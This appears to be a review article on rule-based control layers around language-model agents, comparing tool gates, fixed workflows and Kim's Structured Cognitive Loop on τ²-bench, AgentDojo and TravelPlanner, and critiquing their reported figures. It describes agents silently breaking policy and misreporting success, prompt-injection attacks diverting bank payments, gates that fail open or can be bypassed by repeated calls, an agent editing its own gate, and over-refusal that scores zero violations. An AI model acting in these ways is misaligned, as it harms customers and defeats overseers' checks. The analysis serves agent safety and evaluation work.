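# Rule-based control layers over language-model agents: effects on capability and auditability

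## What is a rule-based control layer, and what would count as success?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task step by step, choosing each step itself and acting through tools. A tool is a function that the model can call to read or change something outside the conversation, such as a customer record or a bank balance. A rule-based control layer is ordinary code, outside the model, that approves, blocks or orders those steps by explicit rules. Companies have reason to want one because a model that follows its written instructions nine times in ten still breaks them once, and it may move money when it does. A layer could make the agent's conduct easier for other people to check and still make the agent worse at its job, so the two effects are separate questions.

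Rule-based control is older than language models. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, and XCON, which configured computer orders, reached their conclusions by applying explicit rules. Kim (2025), in *Bridging Symbolic Control and Neural Reasoning in LLM Agents*, lists their four parts: a knowledge base of rules, a working memory for the facts of the case, an inference engine that applied the rules, and an explanation facility that set out the reasoning. These systems failed on cases their rules didn't match, and experts had to write and maintain every rule by hand. They declined in the 1990s as statistical learning took over. Kim's own design, the Structured Cognitive Loop, puts explicit rules back around a language model, which does the reasoning. Control layers still have the problems of brittleness and upkeep, though in a milder form,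 since the model can handle what the rules leave open.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel an economy ticket because her plans have changed. She bought the ticket ten days ago without insurance, and the airline has not cancelled the flight. Under the airline's policy, the ticket is non-refundable and the agent may not cancel it. This example follows the airline domain of τ²-bench, a benchmark introduced by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025).

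The loop starts with a prompt, which contains the airline's policy, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with text, which in τ²-bench must be either a message to the customer or a tool call, but not both. A tool call is a structured request that gives the name of a function and its arguments, such as a lookup of the reservation. The model cannot run the function itself, so the program around it reads the request, runs the function against the airline's database and adds the result to the prompt. The model then produces its next output from a prompt that includes the fare class, purchase date and insurance status. This cycle repeats until the conversation ends. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, calls and results.

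The agent should look up the reservation, see that it does not qualify for cancellation, and decline. If it instead calls the cancellation function, the reservation is marked as cancelled and the agent tells the customer that everything is done. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call this a silent policy violation. The tool raises no error, and an operator who reads the trace sees a conversation with no apparent problems and a satisfied customer.

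The rule itself is short. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand over to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. With F for "some part already flown" and D, A, B and I for the four conditions in that order, the rule is

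permitted = not F and (D or A or B or I).

*PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a checker for agents' tool calls, expresses the four conditions as the same kind of formula and lists obtaining the customer's reason as a separate requirement. A program can read the booking time and fare class from the database, but someone or something has to interpret the reason the customer wrote. The customer in the example has no insurance, so a program can decide her case from recorded data alone.

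### Four places to put the rule

The simplest place to put the rules is the prompt. τ²-bench puts its whole policy there, with a warning that the booking system does not check the cancellation conditions and that the agent must do so. Prose can express any rule, including ones that no program could test, such as the ban on subjective recommendations. But it does not guarantee compliance, which depends on the model applying the right rule before every change it makes to the database.

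A developer can instead write the check into the cancellation function. Reddy and colleagues call such a tool self-enforcing, and many of the retail tools in τ²-bench work this way. For example, the function that cancels an order first checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If either check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing. The checks apply to everyone who uses the function, including human clerks. But the function can check only the information available to it. If it receives only a reservation number, it cannot verify that the customer agreed to the cancellation. The company must also be able to edit the tool, which it often cannot do with rented software.

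Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either allow or reject. It runs before the tool, changes no data and calls no model. If it rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If a customer falsely claims that she booked this morning, the model may act on that claim, but the gate reads the booking time from the database.

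A correctly written gate guarantees that the forbidden cancellation does not happen. It does not ensure that the agent then finds a permitted way to help, or that it tells the customer the truth about what it did. Even the guarantee against the cancellation depends on what the gate does if its checking code crashes. The gates that Reddy and colleagues built let the call through in that case, which avoids false blocks (rejections of actions that were permitted and needed) but can also allow a forbidden action.

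The most restrictive option is a program that fixes the order of steps. For a cancellation, it would identify the customer, fetch the reservation, check for flown segments, ask for the reason, check the four conditions, get confirmation and only then make the cancellation function available. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd, 2024) recommended a hand-written plan of this sort for tasks that don't vary from case to case, because the models of the time planned poorly. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this type. StateFlow attaches prompts and tool calls to the states of a finite-state machine, and SOP-Agent turns a company's standard procedure into a decision graph that limits what the agent can do at each point.

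If the program is binding, the agent cannot skip a step or take steps out of order. A gate on database changes can miss such errors, and how much that matters depends on the policy. Kang and colleagues found that 54.0% of the requirements in the τ²-bench telecom policy prescribe an order, against 4.7% in the airline policy and 3.6% in the retail policy. A telecom agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and verify the result. It may do all this without accessing the company's database, in which case the gate has nothing to inspect. More generally, Kang and colleagues prove that an ideal binding check keeps a procedure valid if and only if it runs at every point where the agent could first go wrong.

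A fixed order of steps also has weaknesses. A customer whose request has no path in the graph is stuck, and an agent can carry out the step "ask for the reason" and still misread the answer. Some workflows are also not binding. In the system that Kang and colleagues built, a second language model judges whether each step is complete. The code blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent can make the change by repeating the call before the next message.

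### Two claims to measure

A control layer preserves capability if the agent's task success, the share of runs that a benchmark scores as correct, does not fall when the layer is added. A fair comparison uses the same model, tasks and simulated customers with and without the layer. A public leaderboard score is a poor baseline because the layer changes the environment in which the agent runs, as Reddy and colleagues point out about their own numbers. Success can fall because of false blocks, or because the agent keeps running into the same rejection after a correct block and never finds a permitted plan.

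An overall success rate can hide damage to an agent's ability to act. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requiring the agent to refuse and the other 26 as requiring it to act. An agent that refused every request could do well on the 24 while failing all of the 26. Reporting the two groups separately is therefore more useful than giving only the average.

Auditability is how well someone else can tell from the records what an agent did, whether the action was permitted, and why it happened. A control layer can help answer one of these questions without helping with the others.

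An ordinary trace may be enough to establish what happened, because it shows the call to the cancellation function, the reservation number and the result. It is harder to establish whether the call was permitted, because the auditor also needs the rule and the facts it refers to, as they stood at the time. The trace is still enough when the rule is very simple. Seven of the policies in *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) each forbid one kind of completed change outright, and a sample of 300 old benchmark runs, 148 of them from the airline domain, contained 46 violations of the policy against airline cancellations. To check the airline's real rule, an auditor would also need the fare class, the booking time and the stated reason.

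The hardest part is establishing why an action happened. A gate can log why it rejected a cancellation, for example because the ticket was an economy fare bought ten days ago without insurance, but that does not explain why the model proposed the cancellation. The model may write a rationale, but this can differ from what caused the step. A provenance record, which shows the earlier messages and data that influenced the call, narrows the possible explanations but does not settle which is correct.

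### The benchmarks

τ²-bench extends an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, which had retail and airline customer service. Each domain has a written policy, a database and a set of tools, and a second language model plays the customer from a script. The airline domain has 50 tasks and 12 tools, and the retail domain has 115 tasks. The newer telecom domain has 114, and there the customer acts too, on a simulated phone, so the agent has to talk them through steps such as switching off airplane mode.

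In the airline domain, the evaluator compares the final database with an annotated correct one and checks that the agent told the customer certain required facts. In the correct database for the non-refundable ticket, the reservation still stands, so an agent that cancels it fails the task. Because success already depends on a good deal of compliance, a gate can raise the success rate. It could hardly do so on a test that rewarded agents for doing whatever the customer wanted.

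A high score is weak evidence that the agent followed procedure, because the score misses violations that don't affect the outcome. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports two retail runs that received full marks even though the agent changed an address without first getting confirmation. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 perfectly scored runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained at least one breach of procedure, though some were as minor as doing a sum without the required calculator tool. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites an airline study by Rabinovich and colleagues in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

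The scores are also noisy. When Barres and colleagues had annotators read 100 airline conversations, they found 47 errors by the simulated customer, 13 of them serious enough to stop the agent from completing the task. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released a successor, τ³-bench, with fixes to the old domains. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found substantive changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, though the wording of the airline policy was unchanged. Airline scores from before and after the revision are not comparable.

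Because an agent's results vary between runs, both versions also report pass^k, the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. For example, two agents might each succeed in half of their runs. If the first always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^1 and pass^4 are both 50%. If the second has an even chance on every task, its pass^4 is 0.5^4, or about 6%. An airline could rely on the first agent for the tasks it always solves, but could not rely on the second for any task. Researchers estimate pass^k from n recorded runs per task. A task with c successes contributes C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. A task with four successes in five runs therefore contributes 6/10 to pass^2.

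On the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues measured a pass^1 of 64% and a pass^4 of 46% for a GPT 5.4 agent with no control layer. If every task had been equally hard, pass^4 would have been about 17%, so much of the failure is concentrated in particular tasks. Reddy and colleagues found that the far weaker GPT-4o mini dropped from 29.6% at k = 1 to 8.0% at k = 5.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the other benchmark in wide use, tests agents against prompt injection. In this attack, somebody plants instructions in data that a tool will return, such as an email or a bill, and the model, which has no formal way to tell instructions from data, carries them out. The benchmark has four environments: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. In a typical banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker tries to make it send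 as much money as possible to another account. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks the results because a language model acting as judge might be misled by the same planted text.

AgentDojo gives the agent no written policy to follow, and it measures usefulness and safety separately. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. A control layer lowers benign utility if it reduces capability, and lowers the attack success rate if it works. None of these measures is enough on its own. An agent that never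 acts has an attack success rate of zero, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models were often harder to attack, possibly because they could not carry out the attacker's instructions either.

Researchers still use the benchmark, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models through all four of its environments. The benchmark's designers meant others to keep adding attacks, because a defence can easily stop a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. A low success rate for the stock attacks is therefore weak evidence that a control layer would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

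## How do agent architectures separate retrieval, reasoning, control, action and memory?

The airline agent in the cancellation example works from a single prompt that grows with every step. The best-known version of this design is ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. In ReAct, the model writes a short passage of reasoning before each tool call, and this reasoning stays in the prompt with everything else.

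ReAct needs little code and adapts easily to different tasks. Its weakness is that the prompt serves as memory, workspace and control at once. The program does not store facts such as a temperature or a fare class separately, so the model must find them in the prompt and read them correctly. No code checks whether a step is due or has already happened. *Structured Cognitive Loop for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents* (Kim, 2025) describes a ReAct agent that had to choose a destination by temperature. The agent looked up Miami twice with identical arguments, misread the earlier result and chose New York.

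### CoALA and its ancestors

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme called CoALA for describing the parts of an agent. The scheme is based on cognitive architectures, older AI programs that imitated human perception, memory and planning. Those programs ran on productions, rules that pair a condition with an action. In a 1972 example by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a thermostat turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off.

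CoALA is modelled mainly on Soar, a classical cognitive architecture. Soar keeps the current situation in working memory and has three long-term stores: procedural memory for its rules, semantic memory for facts about the world, and episodic memory for its own past. In each decision cycle it compares the conditions of its rules with working memory, uses the matching rules to propose and rank actions, and carries out the best one. Kramer (2025) notes in *Cognitive BASIC* that ACT-R, another classical architecture, makes a similar division between declarative knowledge (what is true) and procedural knowledge (how to do things). Such architectures lost ground partly because writing rules by hand was laborious, which had also set back expert systems, and partly because they could handle only what logical conditions can describe.

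Sumers and colleagues treat the language model as a replacement for the hand-written rules, or productions, each of which turns one string into another. A model that receives a prompt X samples a continuation Y with probability P(Y | X), so it behaves like an enormous set of rules of the form X → XY, from which it draws one at random with learned weights. Nobody has to write these rules, but they can't be read either, so an engineer can't look up which one led to an action, as is possible with Soar's productions.

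CoALA keeps Soar's four kinds of memory. For the airline agent, working memory would hold the current request and fare class, episodic memory would hold the customer's earlier conversations, and semantic memory would hold facts about routes and fares. Procedural memory would consist of the agent's code and the model's weights. External actions, such as sending a message or calling a tool, affect the world, while internal actions affect only memory. The three internal actions are retrieval, which copies information from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, which uses the model to update working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. In each cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions and evaluates them, then either selects one and executes it or rejects them all and proposes again.

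In CoALA's terms, ReAct has no semantic or episodic memory, so it neither retrieves nor learns. It proposes one action per cycle and executes it without evaluating it. A gate like those of Reddy and colleagues would fit into the missing evaluation step, but CoALA does not require a gate. It defines control as the code that runs the decision cycle, and the evaluation may come from a fixed rule, a learned score or another call to the same model. An agent can therefore have every component CoALA describes and still have no rule that code enforces.

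In CoALA, Sumers and colleagues describe a shopping assistant that may read and write its record of past customers but may only read the stock list and its own code. They warn that letting an agent write to procedural memory is much riskier than letting it write elsewhere, because the agent could introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions. Every control layer depends on restricting such writes, since an agent that can edit a gate can also remove it.

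### The Structured Cognitive Loop

Kim's design, the Structured Cognitive Loop, has five modules, including a separate one for control. The September 2025 paper, the source of the Miami example, describes the loop. *Bridging Symbolic Control and Neural Reasoning in LLM Agents*, from November 2025, adds an explanation of how rules enter it and includes the code for two checks.

Retrieval takes the user's request and any outside documents and produces a goal, a list of constraints and the agent's starting evidence.

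The language model handles cognition. It receives the current task record and a standing prompt and produces a structured proposal, but it is not allowed to run tools. The proposal contains an action, its arguments and the memory entries that justify it, such as the recorded temperature in Miami.

Control is a small program that receives the proposal and the task record. It can approve the action, reject it, defer part of it, or write a question into memory for the model to answer in the next cycle. It also decides when the task is finished, but it does not devise actions.

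The action component receives only approved calls. It validates the arguments, runs the tool and converts the result to a standard form, but it is not allowed to choose which tool to run. If a tool fails, the failure goes into memory as an event, so the agent can retry without losing its place.

Memory stores the tool results, the model's judgments and Control's decisions. It gives each entry a timestamp, a type and an address that later proposals can cite. It also carries the task's state from one cycle to the next, replacing ReAct's growing prompt.

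Simplified, the loop in Kim's September paper looks like this:

```
repeat
    record   = read(memory)
    proposal = model(standing_prompt, record)
    verdict  = control(proposal, record)
    if verdict is "approve":
        write(memory, run_tool(proposal))
    if verdict is "defer" or "query":
        write(memory, verdict.notes)
until control finds the goal met in memory
```

Kim gives the example of a user who is choosing between San Francisco and Miami and counts 77°F as hot. The agent should book a flight if one or both cities are hot. If neither is hot, it should send an email saying that the user will stay home. "Otherwise", it should draw the weather in the warmer city.

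At the start the record has a goal and constraints but no observations. The model proposes two weather lookups. Control confirms that neither has already run and approves both, and Action returns 68°F for San Francisco and 82°F for Miami. The record printed in the paper is from the end of the second cycle. Without that cycle's entries, it reads roughly as follows:

```
goal:              choose a destination by temperature
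constraints:       hot = 77°F
observations:      San Francisco  68°F  (get_weather, 12:03)
                   Miami          82°F  (get_weather, 12:03)
judgments:         none
approved actions:  none
pending:           none
finished:          no
```

The two lookups appear only as the sources of the observations. In the second cycle, the model concludes that only Miami is hot and proposes a flight there and a drawing of Miami's weather. Control approves the flight first, then approves the drawing once the booking is confirmed. In the third cycle, the agent compares the outcome with the original instruction and ends the task.

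The booking is correct, but the run has two faults. The conclusion that *only* Miami is hot cites Miami's temperature but not San Francisco's. The drawing is also a mistake, because the instruction already covers both cities being hot, only one, and neither, so its "otherwise" can never apply. Kim treats the drawing as an optional extra, and Control allowed it although the user had not asked for it.

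### Soft symbolic control

Kim calls the way rules work in this loop soft symbolic control. A standing prompt, the Metaprompt, states the rules in prose. Code in the Control module checks each proposal against them and returns rejected proposals to the model, which can try something else. The control is symbolic because the rules are explicit, and soft because a failed check does not stop the task, whereas a contradiction could stop an expert system.

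Kim also allows thresholds to tighten or relax depending on available resources, error patterns or context. Changing thresholds would make the agent harder to audit, because an auditor would have to know which threshold applied when the agent made the decision. Neither of the two checks that Kim prints has a threshold.

A rejection is useful only if the model learns of it. In the September pseudocode, a plain rejection leaves no entry in memory, so the model would start the next cycle from an unchanged record. In the November paper, Control stores the rejected proposal and the reason. In Kim's example, an agent must divide five tasks among four employees, none of whom may receive more than 40% of the total. The model's first plan gives two tasks to Bob, a designer. Control rejects the plan because Bob is overloaded. The model then moves one of his tasks to Dana, a frontend developer, and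 Control approves the new plan.

This example shows how a rejection can lead to a new attempt, but the check itself is faulty. Two tasks out of five is exactly 40%, which the rule allows, so the first plan should have passed. Control rejected that plan because Bob had two tasks, then approved one in which Dana has two. With five tasks and four people, somebody must have at least two, so a check that consistently rejected a 40% share would reject every possible plan. The log preserves both plans and the stated reason for the rejection, which is enough for a reader to find the error.

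Kim revised the November paper three times, most recently in February 2026. A later abstract, under the new subtitle *Structured Cognitive Loop with a Governance Layer*, presents soft symbolic control as a dedicated layer within the loop. In it, Kim repeats the earlier claims, including zero policy violations and complete traceability.

### What the two published checks test

The two checks come to this:

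```
if the proposal lists no evidence:          reject
if memory already holds the evidence
   that this call would fetch:              reject
```

The citation check tests only that the evidence list is not empty. An airline agent could propose to cancel the non-refundable ticket, cite the reservation record that shows an economy fare, and pass. Kim's main test run, which used a scripted stand-in for the language model, contains similar cases. Control passed the first weather lookup, noting that a citation was present, although memory held no weather data yet. In the published log, the final decision cites entries named "api:wx-001" to "api:wx-003", but the stored entries have names such as "wx-miami-001". Code that looked up each cited entry would have rejected that decision.

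A program can check a citation more strictly when the citation has a precise form. In the September paper, a proposal can give as its reason that Miami's recorded temperature is at least 77°F, and a program can look up the entry and test the inequality. That would catch a false premise, but it would still accept "only Miami is hot" based on Miami's temperature alone. To catch that error, the program would also need the rule for the conclusion and would have to test both cities, which amounts to computing the answer itself. No such calculation exists for free-text claims, such as a customer's reason for cancelling.

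The repeat check saves calls and prevents the double lookup in the ReAct example, but it fails when the data may have changed. A flight that was on time an hour ago may since have been cancelled, which would entitle the customer to cancel under the airline's policy. The same problem arises within minutes in the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, where the agent has to check the phone's status, have the customer change a setting, and then repeat the same call with the same arguments to see whether the status has changed.

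Kim acknowledges that memory might go stale in changing environments and leaves open how retrieval would refresh it. The September version of the check handles this better because it compares the tool, the arguments and the "salient context", so a changed context can justify repeating a call. That works only if the designer has specified which changes count. Giving each kind of record an expiry time would be simpler, and the entries in memory already carry timestamps. Reddy and colleagues' gates avoid the problem by reading the airline's database at the moment of the call, whereas Kim's Control module relies on what the agent recorded earlier.

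Code therefore enforces some of the loop's boundaries, while others are instructions in the standing prompt. The code prevents the model from running a tool without approval, requires a citation of some kind and blocks repeats. The instructions are to consult memory, cite relevant evidence and propose no more than the task needs. Kim concedes that the prompt's effect depends on how the model interprets it, and that Control can stop an invalid action but cannot repair invalid reasoning.

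### Two meanings of retrieval

The November paper describes retrieval in two incompatible ways. In the module descriptions, retrieval supplies fresh evidence in every reasoning cycle. In the architecture overview, it runs once, to set up the task, and then only the other four modules repeat. The published log matches the overview, with one retrieval entry at the start and none in the later cycles. The September paper has a retrieval step in each cycle, but that step reads the agent's own memory.

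CoALA distinguishes retrieval, which reads stored information into working memory, from external actions such as querying an outside service. Sumers and colleagues base the distinction on who controls the source. Wikipedia is external because other people can change it without warning, but an offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as memory. If Kim's retrieval happens only once, any later information has to arrive through a tool call, and so through Control. If it happens in every cycle, new documents could reach the model without passing the checks on tool calls, so the design would need a separate rule for admitting them.

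*Epistemic Architecture of Accountable Artificial Agents* (Kim, 2026) supplies such a rule. The framework now accepts only a tool's observation, a human's judgment, or a retrieved document that passes a relevance threshold as a basis for decisions. The system fixes this basis at the start of each turn to prevent circular reasoning. The model's own conclusions do not qualify. This matters because the September design stores judgments such as "only Miami is hot" in the same memory as the temperatures, and the model might cite them as evidence in a later proposal.

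### Programs that call the model

In Kim's loop, the model chooses each step and code can veto it. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an expert instead writes the procedure as ordinary source code, an engine executes it, and the code calls the model only for bounded tasks. The program that fixes the order of steps is the most restrictive place to put a rule.

The main example is a Java server that has run out of memory. An experienced engineer first checks the statistics on memory clean-up, takes a snapshot of memory if the region for long-lived objects is nearly full, and then analyses the snapshot. In the coded version, a rule triggers the snapshot if that region is more than 90% full. The model interprets the diagnostic data and writes the explanation, but the code ensures that the statistics are checked before any snapshot is taken. This order matters because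 taking a snapshot on a machine that is serving customers can disrupt service.

In Qiu and colleagues' framework, a blueprint is a program that a person approves before the task begins, although a model can draft it from a description. They distinguish this from designs that also use code or plans but let the model control the task. In CodeAct, the model writes its actions as Python but still decides at every turn what to do next. In Plan-and-Solve, the model writes a complete plan before it starts, so the plan is as uncertain as the model's other output.

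If Kim's travel task were written as a blueprint, the two lookups, the comparisons with 77°F and the branches would all be code. The model might turn the user's sentence into a list of cities and a threshold, and write the email. The code would compare both temperatures before concluding that only one city was hot. The drawing step would be in a final "else" branch that the program could never reach.

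The model can still influence the path indirectly. Qiu and colleagues list classifying a user's intent among the jobs a blueprint can give to the model. If a later branch depends on that label, a wrong label sends the program down the wrong branch, even if the program itself is reliable. Their code checks that the model's output has the required structure, for example that it is valid JSON (a standard data format), but a wrong answer can still pass this check.

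The toolkit also allows looser arrangements. A developer can bundle several calls into one composite tool, such as one that processes a product return. Code fixes the order of the calls inside the tool, while the model decides when to use it and chooses the order of all other calls.

Sumers and colleagues advise using code sparingly, for general-purpose methods such as search over possible plans, because code is brittle in situations its author did not foresee. Qiu and colleagues would take all responsibility for following rules away from the model. These recommendations only partly conflict, because Qiu and colleagues are writing about procedures that experts already know in detail, while Sumers and colleagues intend CoALA for agents in general. A company could reasonably write a blueprint for refunds and leave open-ended travel advice to the model.

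### Programs inside the model

Cognitive BASIC also gives the agent an explicit program, but the program exists only in the prompt. Kramer writes short programs with numbered lines, in the style of the 1960s teaching language BASIC, and adds a plain-English description of each command. The language model reads both and simulates the execution. It keeps a memory with five fields, for the current text, facts, procedures, contradictions and resolutions, and prints a log entry with the updated contents after each line.

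The main test program looks for contradictions in a text. It loads the text, extracts the factual statements and compares them. If two statements conflict, such as one saying a shop opens at 9am and another saying 10am, the program jumps to a line that reconciles them, perhaps as "uncertain between 9am and 10am". If it finds no contradiction, it ends.

A jump in Cognitive BASIC is an instruction that the model is likely to follow, whereas in ordinary BASIC the computer executes it. No outside program prevents the model from skipping a line or altering a memory field, so the separation between reasoning, control and memory depends on the model following its instructions. The model also writes the log, so an entry recording that line 70 ran is the model's own report, whereas an entry in Kim's log can come from the code that approved or ran the call. Tool use is the exception, because a Cognitive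 BASIC program that needs outside data must currently stop and let an external controller fetch it. Kramer hopes to let the model make such calls itself, which would remove the only boundary that other code now enforces.

The three models Kramer tested completed the whole chain correctly in 60% to 88% of 25 scenarios, and smaller models followed the programs too unreliably to include. Most failures came from missed contradictions. An outside interpreter would not fix those, because it would still need a model to judge whether two statements conflict, but it would make the jumps and memory updates reliable. Ordinary code can easily load text, add entries to a list, count contradictions and jump to a line. Only extracting, comparing and reconciling statements requires a language model, so the same ten-line program could run as a blueprint with three model calls.

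## Does separating these functions improve task performance?

In the September 2025 paper, Kim tested the Structured Cognitive Loop against four agents that kept their working state in the prompt: a standard ReAct agent, a version with minimal instructions, a version that could look up documents, and one that split the task into sub-questions. All five used the same model, tools and sampling settings.

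Kim tested each agent on three kinds of task. In the first, the agent chose a city by temperature, as in the Miami example. In the second, it drafted an email and could send it only if the recipient was in a contact list. In the third, it could generate an image only if a number, such as a sentiment score, passed a threshold. Kim wrote 12 templates for each kind and ran each template with 10 random seeds, for 360 episodes per agent.

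| Agent | Task success | Repeated calls per episode | Episodes that reused earlier results correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Cognitive Loop | 86.3% | 0.47 | 86% |
| ReAct with document lookup | 76.8% | 0.89 | 74% |
| ReAct | 74.1% | 0.96 | 72% |
| Self-ask with search | 73.9% | 0.94 | 73% |
| Zero-shot ReAct | 70.5% | 1.12 | 68% |

The lead over the best rival is 9.5 points. Kim mentions confidence intervals but reports none. If the 360 episodes were independent, the 95% interval for that lead would run from about 4 to 15 points. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the episodes come from only 36 templates, and a template that suits one design can affect ten episodes.

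The number of episodes is also unclear. A note on the results describes three seeds of 120 episodes per scenario, which would make 1,080 episodes per agent. The success rates fit that total better than 360. A rate of 86.3% is impossible with 360 episodes, since 310 successes would be 86.1% and 311 would be 86.4%, but 932 successes out of 1,080 rounds to 86.3%.

Kim does not name the model, so it is unclear whether the lead would hold for a current one. Kim repeated the travel task on a second unnamed model over 60 episodes and reports a result in the same direction, but gives no figures. In the abstract of a later extended revision, Kim reports the same 360 episodes and success rates, and adds new parts to the framework, such as human approval of some steps, but no new measurements.

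All three tasks also suit the design because they test whether an agent remembers a result and holds back an action until a condition is met, the two abilities the loop is built to add. They are a fair test of whether the loop's parts work, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in open-ended research or programming.

Kim then tested the system on the travel task with parts removed. Without external memory, success was 80.1%. Without the Control module, it was 78.6%, and the agent sometimes acted too early again. Without either, the agent did about as well as the prompt-based agents. Kim concludes that memory and control make independent, additive contributions. Checking this would require the full system's success rate on the travel task alone, which the paper doesn't give. If that rate was close to the overall 86.3%, memory added about 6 points and control about 8. If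 these effects are additive, removing both should leave about 72%, which is within the range of the prompt-based agents.

The effect of memory is clearer in the number of repeated calls. Control can recognise a duplicate only if the first call was recorded, and without memory the agent made 0.89 repeated calls per episode, almost as many as ReAct. But the full system still made 0.47, although its Control module should block any call with the same tool, arguments and context as an earlier one. Either Control missed many duplicates, or the measure counted repeats that Control treated as justified.

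### What "zero violations" measures

Kim's November 2025 paper makes stronger claims, reporting zero policy violations, zero repeated calls and complete traceability. The main test replaced the language model with a script written to follow the rules, and the printed results come from a single four-cycle run in which the agent looked up three cities and chose the coolest. Kim used a script so that others could reproduce the run and inspect every step. This is a reasonable way to test the surrounding program, but it cannot show how often a real model would break the rules or solve the task.

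Kim compares these zeros with figures for other agents, such as 3.2 violations per task for ReAct and 4.5 for AutoGPT, but did not run those agents. The figures derive from error rates in three 2023 publications, which used different tasks. Kim acknowledges this and plans a direct comparison.

Kim used a real model, GPT-4o, only in an online travel planner that had handled just over 150 queries. Kim counted no violations and two failures, both caused by services that timed out, for a completion rate of 98.7%. Even if the queries were independent, zero violations in 150 would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 2%. Kim didn't run the planner without the Control module, so the demonstration can't show whether the module helped.

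Even if the count of zero violations were firmly established, it would be weak evidence of capability. The rules in the core test require the agent to cite stored evidence, get Control's approval before a final answer and take only one final action. An agent could follow these rules and still choose the wrong city, and an agent that refused every request would also have no violations. The completion rate doesn't show whether the planner's answers were correct, because Kim describes no check of them.

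A count of violations also does not include false blocks. In the task-allocation example, Control blocked a plan that gave Bob a permitted 40% share, then allowed one that gave Dana the same share. The blocked plan was also within Bob's capacity, which his stored profile lists as two tasks.

The second plan was arguably worse because it took the interface mockups away from Bob, whose listed skills are UX design and prototyping. Kim counts the episode as a success with no violations.

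### Fixed workflows against model-directed agents

Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, compared two ways of controlling agents that translated COBOL programs into Python. In one version, code fixed the order of editing, validation, testing and retries. In the other, the model chose which tools to use, when to retry and when to stop. The two versions otherwise used the same models, prompts, tools and programs. The programs came from a public test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines.

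| Model | Correct outputs, fixed order | Correct outputs, model-directed | Fully successful runs, fixed order | Fully successful runs, model-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

The fixed order scores 0.2 to 0.5 points higher on the average share of test outputs that match those of the original program. The model-directed agent scores 1.6 to 3.4 points higher on the share of runs that produce a program which passes every test without crashing. This could happen if the fixed order leaves more programs with one or two failed tests, while the model-directed agent gets more programs to pass every test but does worse on the rest.

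Lwin and Kumar stress accuracy and stability, and their abstract omits the result on fully successful runs, which might matter most to a company that needs working programs. However, the model-directed agent used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on complex programs, compared with 400,000 to 700,000 with the fixed order. Some of its extra successes may come from extra attempts.

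Qiu and colleagues report a much larger effect, in favour of fixed workflows. They tested their blueprint on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent must write an itinerary that satisfies the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, and unstated common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4, 35.56% of the blueprint's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a Google system that divides the work among specialised agents, and 10.40% for ReAct.

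The gain came from the common-sense rules, which the blueprint checked in code. The blueprint satisfied all of these rules in 54.44% of plans, compared with 31.00% for ATLAS. It did slightly worse than ATLAS on the explicit requirements, at 38.89% compared with 42.00%.

Qiu and colleagues describe these figures as averages of three runs over 1,000 test tasks, but no such average rounds to 35.56%, 54.44% or 38.89%. Those percentages match 64, 98 and 70 out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set. The rivals' 18.00% and 10.40% can't be shares of 180, so the blueprint and its rivals may have been tested on different tasks. Qiu and colleagues also count only 11 common-sense violations in 1,000 of the blueprint's plans, but if 45.56% of those plans broke at least one common-sense rule, there must have been at least 455 violations.

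The blueprint might have scored higher only because its designers had given it more rules. To test this, Qiu and colleagues added the same rules to the other systems' prompts and ran 100 tasks. The blueprint scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5, CodeAct 19.0 and ReAct 17.0. This would be good evidence that enforcing rules in code improves on stating them in the prompt, but the scale is unclear. Qiu and colleagues define the score as the average of two rates of satisfied constraints. By that formula, ReAct scores about 62 on the full benchmark without the extra rules, so its 17.0 with them is hard to explain if the 100 tasks are representative.

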